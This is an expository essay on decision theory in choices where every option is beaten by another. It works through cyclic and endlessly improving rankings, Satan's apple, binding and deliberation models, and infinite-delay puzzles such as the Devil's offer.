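# Rational Choice When Every Option Is Worse Than Another

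## What does it mean for every option to be beaten by another?

Rational choice theory studies how an agent should choose among the available options, given how it ranks them. Its simplest rule is to take the best option. In some choices there is no best option, because for every option, another available one is strictly better. This can happen in two ways. The ranking may run in a circle, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Or the options may improve without end, as when someone can ask for any number of good days and more days are always better.

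Such choices come up in ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of religion, and economists and mathematicians meet them when they ask whether an optimization problem has a solution. The encyclopedia entry *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne 2001) lists the choice among infinitely many options with no most valuable one as one of the subject's puzzles. Its later version (Vallentyne and Rubio 2019) adds that in such choices standard rules like "maximize" conflict with other principles that look just as plausible. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, compares cases where the options keep getting better without end with cases where they beat one another in a circle, and finds that a definition that handles one kind can fail on the other.

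### Best options and maximal options

One option *beats* another when it is strictly better in whatever ranking governs the choice, such as a ranking by preference, moral value or money. More precisely, x beats y when x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. A *best* option is at least as good as every other available option. A *maximal* option is one that no available option beats.

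The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people confuse these two similar-sounding definitions. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) describes a man called Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf concludes that neither rescue is at least as good as the other, so he doesn't consider them equally good. His third option, doing nothing, is worse than both. No option beats either rescue, so both are maximal. Neither is best, because a best option would have to be at least as good as the other rescue. Ashraf still has guidance, since he may carry out either rescue but should not do nothing.

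A best option is always maximal. A maximal option is also best if the ranking is *complete*, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. In a complete ranking, if y does not beat x, then x is at least as good as y. A maximal option is not beaten by any option, so it is at least as good as all of them and is therefore best.

It follows that "every option is beaten by another" is a stronger condition than "there is no best option". Ashraf has no best option, but he has two that nothing beats. In the circular and endless cases, there is no maximal option either.

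### A circle and an endless climb

A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A *cycle* is a finite series of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle, because transitivity would then imply that A beats A, and nothing is strictly better than itself. But a ranking without cycles can still fail to be transitive, as Muñoz notes. If A beats B and B beats C, but A and C are unranked, the ranking is not transitive, yet it contains no cycle, and A is maximal because no option beats it.

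A cycle can arise when someone must rent one of three flats and counts one as better than another if it beats the other on at least two of rent, size and quiet.

| | Rent | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | first | third | second |
| Flat B | second | first | third |
| Flat C | third | second | first |

A beats B on rent and quiet, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and quiet. Whichever flat she signs for, another on the list beats it. Her rule is easy to state and doesn't look foolish, though one could reasonably object that it is a poor guide to which flat is better overall. Philosophers disagree about whether betterness itself could be cyclic. Muñoz suspects that it could not, but takes seriously Larry Temkin's and Stuart Rachels's arguments that it could.

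For an example of the endless kind, suppose someone may name any whole number and will then receive that many good days. If she names 10, then 11 would have been better, and likewise n + 1 beats n for every n. The ranking is still complete and transitive, with no cycles. In a grimmer version by the philosopher Christoph Fehige, a man called John speaks a number n and thereby relieves n people of starvation.

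*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a powerful being, Omega, that rewards the chooser in units of utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for her). The essay stipulates that the chooser is immortal and that Omega compensates her for the time and effort of specifying her number. Without these conditions, the puzzle can disappear. A mortal has time to specify only finitely many numbers, and one of those is the largest. If each further digit takes effort, there may also be a point at which continuing is no longer worthwhile.

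Repeatedly trading up has different results in the two cases. The tenant who starts with flat C moves to B, then to A, and then back to C. The person who keeps raising her number never returns to an earlier one, and each new number beats all the earlier ones, not just the last. An *improving sequence* is an infinite series of different options, under a transitive ranking, in which each option is worse than the next.

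### When a maximal option must exist

If there are finitely many options and the ranking has no cycles, at least one option is maximal, meaning that no option beats it. To prove this, we can start with any option and move from each option to one that beats it, stopping if there is none. Since there are finitely many options, we must either stop or return to an option we have already visited. Returning would mean that the ranking has a cycle, which we assumed it doesn't. So we must stop, and we stop only at a maximal option.

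*Optimization and Beyond* (2024), an essay in the *Journal of Philosophy*, credits the general result to Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). In a complete ranking, a maximal option is also best. So if a finite menu has no best option, the ranking must contain a cycle or a pair of options that the agent cannot rank.

A ranking free of cycles guarantees a maximal option on any finite menu, but a particular menu can have one even if the ranking contains a cycle. If we add a flat D that beats A, B and C, then D is maximal even though the other three still form a cycle. But an agent who wants a maximal option on *every* finite menu she might face does need a ranking free of cycles, because a menu might contain only the options in a cycle.

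With infinitely many options, the proof fails because a search can go on forever without repeating an option. If larger whole numbers beat smaller ones, for example, every number is beaten by the next. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2026) explain in *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* that the absence of cycles is then no longer enough, and that some structure recording which options lie near one another is also needed. Bergstrom (1975) proved the standard result in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, which is that a continuous ranking without cycles has a maximal option on any compact set. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, traces an older version for transitive rankings to a lemma in a 1945 article by Alexander Wallace.

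The ranking is *continuous*, in the sense needed here, if whatever beats an option x also beats every option sufficiently close to x. A set of numbers is *compact* if it is bounded, meaning it fits between two fixed numbers, and closed, meaning it contains every number its members come arbitrarily close to. The general definition, which covers options of any kind, uses open regions. A region is open if, for each option in it, all sufficiently close options are also in it. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open regions covers it, finitely many of those regions already cover it.

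That definition lets the proof reduce the infinite case to the finite one. Suppose the set is compact, the ranking is continuous and has no cycles, and every option is beaten by another. For each option y, the region of options that y beats is open, by continuity. Since every option is beaten, these regions together cover the whole set, and by compactness finitely many of them do, say those of y₁, y₂, …, yₖ. Every option is therefore beaten by at least one of these k options, and that includes y₁, …, yₖ themselves. So they form a finite menu with no maximal option, and by the search argument such a menu contains a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the ranking has none.

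The whole numbers fail the test because they are unbounded. The region that a number n beats is the set of numbers below n. Together, these regions cover all the whole numbers, but any finite selection of them leaves out every number from some point on.

Changing the notion of nearness doesn't help. If larger and larger numbers count as closer and closer to 0, the set becomes compact, but continuity fails because 1 beats 0 without beating the huge numbers now near 0. Any other notion of nearness must violate compactness or continuity, because if both held there would be a largest whole number.

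If the options are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and larger numbers are better, then every option is beaten by another. For any x in the set, the number halfway between x and 1 is also in the set and is larger than x. The set is bounded, but it has no best option because it is not closed. Its members get arbitrarily close to 1, which is not in the set. Adding 1 makes the set compact, with 1 as its best option.

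Adding the missing point doesn't always work, though. Muñoz describes a dial that can be set to any number from 0 to 1, inclusive. Between the ends, higher settings bring better results, but exactly 0 or exactly 1 brings disaster. This set of options is compact, but continuity fails, because a setting of 0.5 beats 1 but doesn't beat 0.99, 0.999, or any other setting just short of 1. The improving settings approach 1, which is available but terrible. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines a family of problems with this structure, including Satan's apple, in which Eve gains from each further piece she takes but loses badly if she takes infinitely many.

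Compactness and continuity are sufficient but not necessary for a best option to exist. For example, the set of numbers above 0 up to and including 1 is not compact, but if larger numbers are better, 1 is the best option.

One could try to avoid all this by ruling that decision theory doesn't apply to infinite menus. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, regard such a ban as a last resort, because it looks ad hoc and doesn't explain what the puzzles have in common. The ban also wouldn't help with the three flats, since that menu is finite.

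### Bounded and unbounded improvement

Suppose that naming n brings a value of 1 − 1/n instead of n. The values are now 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. There is still no best number to name, since n + 1 always beats n. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* uses a similar pair of cases to find the source of the problem. In its bounded version, the agent names any real number r above 0 and receives 1 − r, so r/2 would always have been better. No payoff exceeds 1, so unlimited utility can't be the cause. The essay attributes the problem to the set of options, whose values have no maximum.

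That account correctly explains why there is no best option, but it leaves out a difference that matters to the person choosing. The *supremum* of a set of values is the lowest value that no option exceeds, whether or not any option reaches it. For the values 1 − 1/n, the supremum is 1. An agent who names 100 falls short of it by 0.01, and one who names a million falls short by a millionth. No choice is best, but she can make the shortfall, and so the most she could still gain, smaller than any positive amount ε by naming a number larger than 1/ε. For the values n, there is no finite supremum, and whatever number she names, another would have brought her a million days more. Vallentyne writes that morality can here demand at most that we "almost maximize" or do enough, but "almost maximize" has a clear sense only when the values have a finite supremum.

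The distinction depends on how much better each option is, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Valuing each whole number n at n or at 1 − 1/n gives the same order. Someone who cares less and less about each additional good day might value n days at 1 − 1/n, and for her the original offer of days is a bounded case.

If she chooses by expected value (the average of the possible values, weighted by their chances), her attitude to risk would show which kind of agent she is. Suppose she can exchange a certain 100 days for a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of a single day and a 98 per cent chance of some larger number. If she values n days at n, she accepts when the larger number is at least 103. If she values them at 1 − 1/n, her 100 days are worth 0.99 and the gamble is always worth less than 0.98, so she refuses however large the number is.

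### Incomparability and ignorance

Two other difficulties can look like these to the person facing them. One is incomparability, which is Ashraf's trouble. His ranking has a gap, so he has two maximal options but no best one. The person naming a number has no gaps in her ranking. She can compare any two numbers, and every number she might choose is worse than some other. The tenant can also compare every pair of flats. *Optimization and Beyond* divides the situations without a best option into those with a cycle and those with an incomplete ranking. That division is exhaustive for the finite menus the essay considers, but it doesn't cover the name-a-number case.

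The other difficulty is not knowing which option is best. Sen illustrates it with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. One stack was very likely larger, so there was a best option that the donkey couldn't identify. Sen calls this kind of incompleteness tentative, since more information or thought might remove it, and he points out that the donkey should have gone to either stack rather than starve. A mortal who may name any number she has time to specify is in a similar position, because some number is the largest she could manage but she doesn't know which. The immortal in Omega's game, however, already knows what she would get for every number, and further study would only confirm that each one is worse than the next.

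## Why does sound reasoning about each piece lead Eve to take the whole apple?

In Satan's apple, Eve faces infinitely many choices. Each seems to have an obvious right answer, but following all of those answers gets her expelled from the Garden of Eden. As Arntzenius and colleagues tell it, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take and eat whichever pieces she likes. If she takes only finitely many, there is no penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, adds that skipping some pieces may not be enough to save her, since taking just the even-numbered ones would also get her expelled.

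Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time, beginning with piece 1. If she is going to take finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and she still stays in the Garden. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she must leave whether or not she takes piece 1, so she may as well have it as a consolation. Taking piece 1 therefore *dominates* refusing it, meaning that it does better whatever else she takes. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

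Satan's claim about each piece is correct. Adding or removing one piece cannot change whether a collection is finite or infinite, so no single piece affects whether Eve stays.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. Piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth and so on. Eating a piece is worth its size, and expulsion is worth −10. The first n pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ in total, which approaches 1 as n grows. Taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this kind of drop a discontinuity at infinity. The *limit option*, the option an improving sequence approaches, is far worse than the options leading up to it.

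### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose Eve must choose her whole collection of pieces in a single decision. Satan infers that she must choose a collection that includes piece 1, since taking that piece dominates refusing it. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this inference and explain its appeal by comparing it with choosing an outfit for a party.

An outfit combines shoes, socks, trousers and so on, with finitely many possibilities for each. Suppose one pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of the remaining clothes. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. Any best outfit must include the green trousers, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it.

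The swap works for Eve too, since adding piece 1 improves any collection that lacks it. But the proof must also start from a best outfit, and Eve has no best collection. Adding one more piece would improve any finite collection, and taking none would be better than taking infinitely many. So the claim that no best collection lacks piece 1 is true only because there is no best collection.

The difference also appears when the improvements are made one at a time. Someone dressing for a party can replace each item with its dominant alternative and finish after finitely many replacements. Each outfit beats the one before, so by transitivity the last beats the first. Eve can also add piece 1, then piece 2, and so on, and each collection beats the one before. But no finite series of additions produces the whole apple, so transitivity doesn't imply that the whole apple beats any of these collections,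 and in fact each of them beats it.

The inference can hold even when there are infinitely many pieces. Suppose two collections count as close if they agree on a long initial run of pieces. The set of all collections is then compact, which guarantees a maximal option when the ranking is continuous and has no cycles. So if Eve's ranking were continuous, she would have a best collection, and the argument about the green trousers would apply to her unchanged. Her ranking is discontinuous because taking piece 1 alone is better than taking everything but not better than taking the first million pieces, which is close to taking everything. Without the penalty, Satan's advice would be good, and the whole apple would be the best choice.

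Pruss proposes a principle that preserves some of this piece-by-piece reasoning. It applies to decisions among finitely many packages of bets, fixed in advance, where each package depends on events independent of all the other events and decisions. If the overall outcome is the sum of the separate outcomes, and each package has a well-defined utility, then one should maximize utility every time. Eve's case is not a counterexample, because her outcome is not such a sum. The pleasure of eating adds up piece by piece, but the −10 doesn't belong to any piece. Pruss suspects that it matters whether a paradox violates this principle, but says he can't quite identify why and concedes that a principle with so many conditions may look ad hoc.

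So if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she is mistaken to follow Satan. Rationality doesn't require her to take an option just because it is dominant within one part of an infinite choice. She should choose a finite collection of pieces, preferably a large one, although another collection will always be better.

### Choosing one piece at a time

In the other version, Eve decides about piece 1, then about piece 2, and so on. The offers have to speed up. In Meacham's telling, Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered every piece by the end of two minutes. If he offered one piece a day instead, Eve could go on eating forever and never reach a day by which she had taken infinitely many. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, notes this way out but calls it a pseudo-solution, because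 other puzzles with the same structure don't allow it.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the story leaves out two things that determine what Eve should do. One is whether she can *bind* herself, which means making her later choices follow a plan she can't revise. The other is how she expects her present choice to affect her later ones.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. She is then placed much as if she were choosing all her pieces at once. No plan is best, since a plan to take a million and one pieces would be better, but she has plenty of good plans and no reason to choose a ruinous one.

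However, the binding must be very reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even tiny chances of a lapse can defeat it. Suppose Eve resolves to take nothing more, but has an independent 0.0000001 chance of taking each later piece anyway. Her chance of getting through the next ten million pieces without a lapse is about 37 per cent, and for a hundred million it is about 1 in 22,000. This chance approaches zero as the number of pieces grows, so she is practically certain to lapse eventually. After each lapse she still has infinitely many pieces ahead of her, so the same calculation applies. With probability 1, she takes infinitely many pieces and loses the Garden.

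Imperfect binding could still help Eve. If her chance of a lapse started at 0.00000005 and halved with each piece, the chances would add up to 0.0000001, and the probability of even one lapse would be no more than that. Eve is ruined in Dreier's example because the chances never shrink, so their sum is infinite.

Suppose that Eve can't bind herself, but her present choice influences her later ones. She might be confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Then she should refuse it, since eating no apple is better than being expelled. Satan held her other choices fixed in his reasoning, which is a mistake if her present choice changes them.

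In the remaining case, Eve can't bind herself and is always sure that her present choice has no influence on the others. Arntzenius and colleagues accept Satan's conclusion that rationality then requires her to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. With Meacham's numbers, taking piece n makes her better off by exactly 1/2ⁿ, whatever she does with the other pieces. It therefore raises her expected utility by 1/2ⁿ, however likely she thinks she is to take infinitely many.

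Eve could plan in advance to take a million pieces and stop, but nothing prevents her from dropping the plan. After the millionth piece, taking one more is again better than refusing, and by assumption it won't lead to anything else.

Arntzenius and colleagues think that revisable plans can sometimes be useful. They describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so at each step he has no reason to prefer either. If forming an intention to say "1" every time would make him more likely to win, he is irrational not to form it. Unlike Eve, who has a reason to depart from her plan at every piece after the millionth, Fred never has a reason to depart from his.

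Eve can end up taking the whole apple even if she compares plans instead of single acts. Rubio discusses a rule from *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that forbids an act if some alternative available at that point belongs to a plan better than every plan containing the act. Suppose Eve refuses piece 1. With Meacham's sizes, the rest of the apple is worth only 1/2, so no plan that begins this way can give her more than that. Taking pieces 1 and 2 and then stopping would give her 3/4, so the rule forbids her to refuse piece 1. It forbids her to refuse each later piece for the same reason, so she takes them all. A different plan justifies taking each piece, and she carries out none of these plans.

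### The advisors in their cubicles

To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors, one for each piece. The advisors sit in separate cubicles, decide at the same moment and care only about Eve. Advisor 37 knows that his decision can't influence anyone else's. We can even suppose that the others have already decided. Adding his piece does no harm if they have accepted finitely many, and if they have accepted infinitely many, Eve has to leave whatever he decides. So he should accept his piece, and so should every other advisor.

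This is odd because the advisors have no conflict of interest. In a finite group whose members share one aim, there is always a best combination of choices, and no member can improve on it by changing only his own choice. Eve has infinitely many advisors, and they have no best combination. In any combination that keeps her in the Garden, infinitely many advisors refuse, and each of them could give her more apple by accepting. The only combination that no single advisor could improve is the one in which they all accept.

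This question is not settled even among people who accept expected utility, because the verdict depends on how advisor 37 thinks about the other advisors.

*Causal decision theory*, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept, evaluates an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. If advisor 37 believes the others reason as he does, refusing his piece gives him evidence that they refuse theirs too, although it doesn't cause them to. Under evidential decision theory, that evidence is a reason to refuse.

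Suppose an advisor is certain that everyone will decide as he does. Accepting then means an outcome of −9 and refusing means 0, so under the evidential theory he should refuse. A much weaker correlation between their decisions could also be enough to make refusing better. His piece is worth about 7 trillionths of a unit, and expulsion would mean a loss of 10 units. If accepting raised his estimate of the chance of expulsion by one in a trillion, and changed nothing else he expected, refusing would be better. But if all the advisors are certain that they decide alike, they all refuse and Eve gets no apple. She avoids expulsion but does worse than if she had taken a single piece.

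How much the two theories disagree about Eve depends on the details. Meacham stipulates that she regards her choices as both causally and evidentially independent, in which case both theories tell her to take every piece. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, finds this stipulation contrived. On a natural reading, taking one piece is strong evidence that Eve will take others, since she is the same person facing nearly the same choice. Bales suggests that the more the story has to rule this out, the less we can rely on our intuitions about it.

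### Is Eve's inability to bind herself an excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve is ruined in the no-influence case because she can't bind herself, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

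Meacham takes binding here to mean having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some complete plan. It can't just mean having the willpower to carry out one's plans, because an agent who follows standard decision theory at every piece will take every piece, and so can't also carry out a plan to stop.

Meacham's main objection is that giving Eve extra options changes the problem. The complaint was that the theory gives disastrous advice to someone without those options, and showing that it would advise her well in a different situation doesn't answer that. He compares this with a defence of causal decision theory in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, an excellent predictor, is probably waiting in whichever city he will choose. As soon as he settles on one city, causal decision theory favours the other. Some defenders reply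 that the difficulty disappears if he can let a random device decide. But a device that Death can't predict would raise his chance of survival from almost zero to 50 per cent, which puts him in a very different position. Meacham adds that being omniscient would help too, but we can't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't.

He does accept a weaker excuse. If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then no particular rule is at fault for failing to avoid it. But he argues that some rules do avoid it. One is what he calls cohesive decision theory, under which an agent follows the complete strategy that looks best by her initial beliefs and values. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. If Eve used causal decision theory at the start to choose a rule to follow throughout, she would rank a rule of taking only the first 100 pieces far above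 causal decision theory itself.

This counts against the Binding Principle as a general excuse, but cohesive decision theory gives Eve only limited help. She has no best strategy to act on, because stopping one piece later is always better. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any option within a tiny margin of the supremum. With a margin of one millionth, Eve may follow any strategy of taking the first n pieces and then stopping, if n is at least 20. But every piece is included in some permitted strategy, so Eve could take them all, acting on a permitted strategy each time, and still lose the Garden. Meacham recognizes that his rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. He notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can make stopping obligatory, at least if Eve has already planned or committed herself to it.

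Under such a rule, Eve must refuse the million-and-first piece even though taking it would give her more apple and affect nothing else. Arntzenius and colleagues would object that she makes decisions one at a time, and that if each is rational, decision theory provides no further grounds for criticizing her. They reject norms that apply only to whole sequences, because such norms would give her no motive at the moment of choosing. Meacham's objection shows that her inability to bind herself doesn't excuse the theory, but it doesn't identify a piece that she was wrong to take. His alternative also has a drawback in other cases. It would require an alcoholic to go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects that she would drink.

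Bales defends causal decision theory differently. The case against it assumes that a sequence of choices is irrational if the agent could foresee that another would leave her better off. But in Satan's apple, every sequence has a foreseeably better alternative, including stopping after 100 pieces, so this assumption can't show that taking everything is a special failure. One could answer that only expulsion leaves Eve worse off than she was at the start. Bales replies that this gives too much weight to the status quo. Still, wherever Eve started, taking everything is worse than taking any finite collection, and it falls short of the supremum by 10, while stopping after 100 pieces falls short by 1/2¹⁰⁰.

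### A model of Eve's deliberation

So far, Eve's expectations about her later choices have been given as part of the story. But she will make those choices herself, and thinking about them may change what she expects. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, the philosophers Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek model this process, building on work by Brian Skyrms. In their simplified version of the game, Eve loses the Garden only if she takes every piece, and she can't take any more once she refuses one.

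Let qₙ be the probability, by Eve's estimate, that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. Once she has taken the first n pieces, her chance of taking all the rest is the infinite product qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × …. This product can be positive even if every factor is below 1, provided the factors approach 1 quickly enough.

Suppose Eve is certain to take piece 1, and from piece 2 onwards her chance of refusing piece n is 1/n². We can compare this with a case where that chance is 1/n.

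| Pieces offered so far | Chance she has taken them all, if she refuses piece n with chance 1/n² | The same, with chance 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| N | (N + 1)/2N | 1/N |
| All | 0.5 | 0 |

If none of the refusal chances is 1, the product is positive exactly when their sum is finite. If the sum is finite, the chances beyond some piece add up to less than, say, 0.01. The probability that she refuses at least one later piece is at most that sum, so once she gets that far she has at least a 99 per cent chance of taking all the rest. If the sum is infinite, then because 1 − u is never greater than e⁻ᵘ, the chance of taking a run of pieces is at most e raised to minus the sum of their refusal chances, which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit.

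These chances determine which choice looks better. With Meacham's values, Eve keeps 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ if she refuses piece n. If she takes it, she gets at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she stops later and −9 if she never stops. When her chance of refusing piece n is 1/n, she is certain to stop eventually, so taking is better at every piece. When it is 1/n², her chance of never stopping after she takes piece n is n/(n + 1), which is at least one half, so refusing is better at every piece.

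Either way, her calculation undermines the expectations it started from. The Eve who expected to stop now has reason to go on, and the Eve who thought she might well go on for ever has reason to stop. In the model she adjusts her probabilities and calculates again, using a rule from evolutionary theory called the replicator dynamics. Let T be the expected utility of taking a piece and R that of refusing it, after adding a constant to make all the utilities positive. Her new probability of taking the piece is

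q′ = qT / (qT + (1 − q)R).

The probability rises if T is greater than R and falls if T is smaller, except that the rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Eve is in *equilibrium* when no further calculation would change any of her probabilities.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that in every equilibrium each qₙ, the chance that Eve takes piece n, is either 0 or 1. Suppose first that her chances of refusing each piece have an infinite sum. Then her chance of taking every piece is zero, and taking each piece is better than refusing it. Any qₙ strictly between 0 and 1 would therefore rise, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

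Now suppose that the sum is finite. As Eve goes further, her chance of taking all the remaining pieces approaches 1, so beyond some piece N refusing is better. Any probability of taking a piece that lies strictly between 0 and 1 would fall there, so in equilibrium each is 0 or 1. Because the sum is finite, only finitely many can be 0, and we can choose N large enough that every later probability is 1. In equilibrium, no earlier probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 either. Suppose some did, and let piece k be the last of them, so that every probability after k is 0 or 1. If one of these is 0, Eve is sure to stop later, so taking piece k is better and its probability rises. If they are all 1, taking piece k leads to ruin, so its probability falls. Either way the probability changes, so Eve was not in equilibrium.

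One equilibrium has q₁₀₁ = 0 and every other probability equal to 1. Eve takes exactly 100 pieces and stops, without binding herself. This apparent solution depends on what she believes about pieces she never reaches. She refuses piece 101 because she is certain that taking it would lead her to take all the rest. Yet at piece 102 she would have just as good a reason to refuse. She keeps this belief only because the updating rule can't move a probability away from 1.

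In every equilibrium, Eve is certain of at least one choice that her own expected utilities don't support. If her probability of taking a piece is 0 for infinitely many pieces, taking is better at every piece, including those she is certain to refuse. If it is 0 for only finitely many, she is certain to take every piece after the last of those, although refusing would be better at each.

The simplified rules also matter because refusing a piece ends the game, so a constant refusal chance of one in ten million is enough to make Eve certain to stop eventually. In the original game, she can refuse a piece and take later ones, so with the same refusal chance she would still take infinitely many. Bales notes that Bartha, Barker and Hájek leave it unclear whether their discussion extends to every version of the puzzle. Their discussion doesn't remove the difficulty in the no-influence case, where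 taking each piece is better whatever probabilities Eve assigns to her other choices.

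## When should one end a delay that always pays?

Eve could escape ruin if Satan offered only one piece a day, but a slower pace doesn't always help. Rubio shows this with a case called St Peter's offer, which he takes from Bartha, Barker and Hájek. A woman who has just died may spend as many days in Heaven as she makes marks in an infinitely long notebook, but she must make the marks in Hell. If a mark takes a second, each second in Hell adds a day in Heaven. One more mark is always worth making, yet if she never stops, she stays in Hell for eternity.

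Eve has lost the Garden by the end of two minutes, but the woman with the notebook never reaches a point where she has lost, because however long she waits, she can still stop and collect what she has earned.

### Wine, days in Hell and a game of chance

The philosopher John Pollock described a gentler case in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* retells. EverBetter Wine improves forever. A mortal owner should drink it while she still can, but an immortal owner who always waits for it to improve will never drink it.

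In "Trumped", by Arntzenius and colleagues, waiting involves suffering. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After that he would return to Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again.

We can count a day in Heaven as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. After k days in Hell, God owes Donald 2k days in Heaven, so if he stops then, his net gain is 2k − k = k. Stopping after 10 days brings a gain of 10, and stopping after 1,000 brings a gain of 1,000. But by the end of day 1,000 he has had 1,000 bad days and no good ones. If he accepts every deal, the number of days he is owed grows forever, but he never spends any of them in Heaven.

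In Edward Gracely's case of the Devil's offer (1988), waiting increases the chance of winning rather than the size of the reward. The Devil lets Ms C, who is in Hell, play a game once. If she wins she goes to Heaven, and if she loses she stays in Hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 tomorrow, and n/(n + 1) on day n, so waiting from day n to day n + 1 raises it by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). After a year, according to Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012), her chance is about 0.997268, and another day would add only about 0.000007. Even that gain seems worth another day of torment, since eternal joy is at stake.

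Expected value can't rank the days if Heaven has infinite value. The usual argument for waiting is that 0.000007 times an infinite value is infinite, but half of an infinite value is also infinite, so playing today already has infinite expected value. The puzzle remains if Ms C cares more about any improvement in her chance of Heaven than about one more day in Hell.

If the future were finite, she would have a best day to play. Suppose everything ended after a million days, and she valued a day in Heaven at 1 and a day in Hell at 0. Playing on day n would be worth (1,000,000 − n) × n/(n + 1), which is highest on day 999. With a hundred million days, the best day would be day 9,999. The best day comes later as the future gets longer, roughly in proportion to the square root of its length, so an endless future has no best day.

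In Bertram's version (*Gambling with the devil*, 2003), the Devil tosses a fair coin n times on day n, and a single head is enough for release. The chance of losing halves each day, so it falls below one in a million on day 20. With Gracely's odds, it takes about 2,700 years to fall that low.

One of Bertram's readers, Nicholas Weininger, pointed out that there is a best day to play if the total badness of eternal Hell is finite, which could happen if the sufferer gradually gets used to it. If each day is 99.99 per cent as bad as the day before, and she wants only to minimize her expected suffering, she should play on day 13 in the coin version. With Gracely's odds, days 99 and 100 tie for best.

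### What the cases have in common

| Case | What one more step brings | What it costs | What never stopping brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverBetter Wine | A better wine | Nothing | No wine |
| The Devil's offer | A better chance of Heaven | A day in Hell | Hell for ever |
| "Trumped" | Two more days in Heaven | A day in Hell | Hell for ever |
| St Peter's offer | One more day in Heaven | The time to make a mark, in Hell | Hell for ever |

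All four cases share the structure of Satan's apple, which Rubio states in terms of utilities. The utilities rise along the series and either approach a value above the limit option's utility or grow without bound. From some point on, every option in the series is therefore better than the limit option.

The limit option, endless delay, need not be worse than *every* finite delay. If EverBetter Wine were so harsh in its first year that drinking it then was worse than going without, never opening the bottle would be better than opening it that year, but still worse than opening it at any date from some later year onwards. In the other three cases, endless delay is worse even than stopping at once.

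The possible gain from delay is bounded in some cases but not in others. Ms C can make her chance of losing as small as she likes, so she eventually has little left to gain by waiting. After a million days in Hell, however, Donald could still double his gain by staying another million.

### What Donald overlooks

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald goes wrong by ignoring the deals he will accept later. Two days in Heaven for one in Hell is a good trade if he will eventually go to Heaven, but tonight's deal brings him nothing if he is going to accept every later deal too.

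They add that the story is too incomplete to settle which deals Donald should accept. It omits whether God makes further offers after a refusal and whether Donald knows in advance what the offers will be. These details can remove the problem. If God renewed the offer after each visit to Heaven, Donald could spend one day in Hell, collect his two days in Heaven, and start again. He would gain a net day in Heaven every three days, forever, without accumulating days in Heaven that he is owed but never receives.

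Suppose instead that a refusal ends the offers, and that Donald knows this. He is then better placed than Eve was when her choices had no influence on one another, because any single refusal gets him out of Hell, while no single refusal could save her. Accepting also doesn't dominate refusing. After k deals, refusing gives him a net gain of k. Accepting gives him more than k if he stops later, and an eternity in Hell if he never stops.

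Donald therefore reasons better when he takes his later choices into account, but this doesn't settle which day he should stop. Like Eve in the model where one refusal ends the game, he has reason to go on if he expects to stop later, and reason to stop if he expects to go on forever. If he instead committed to a stopping day at the start, he would again face the problem of naming a number.

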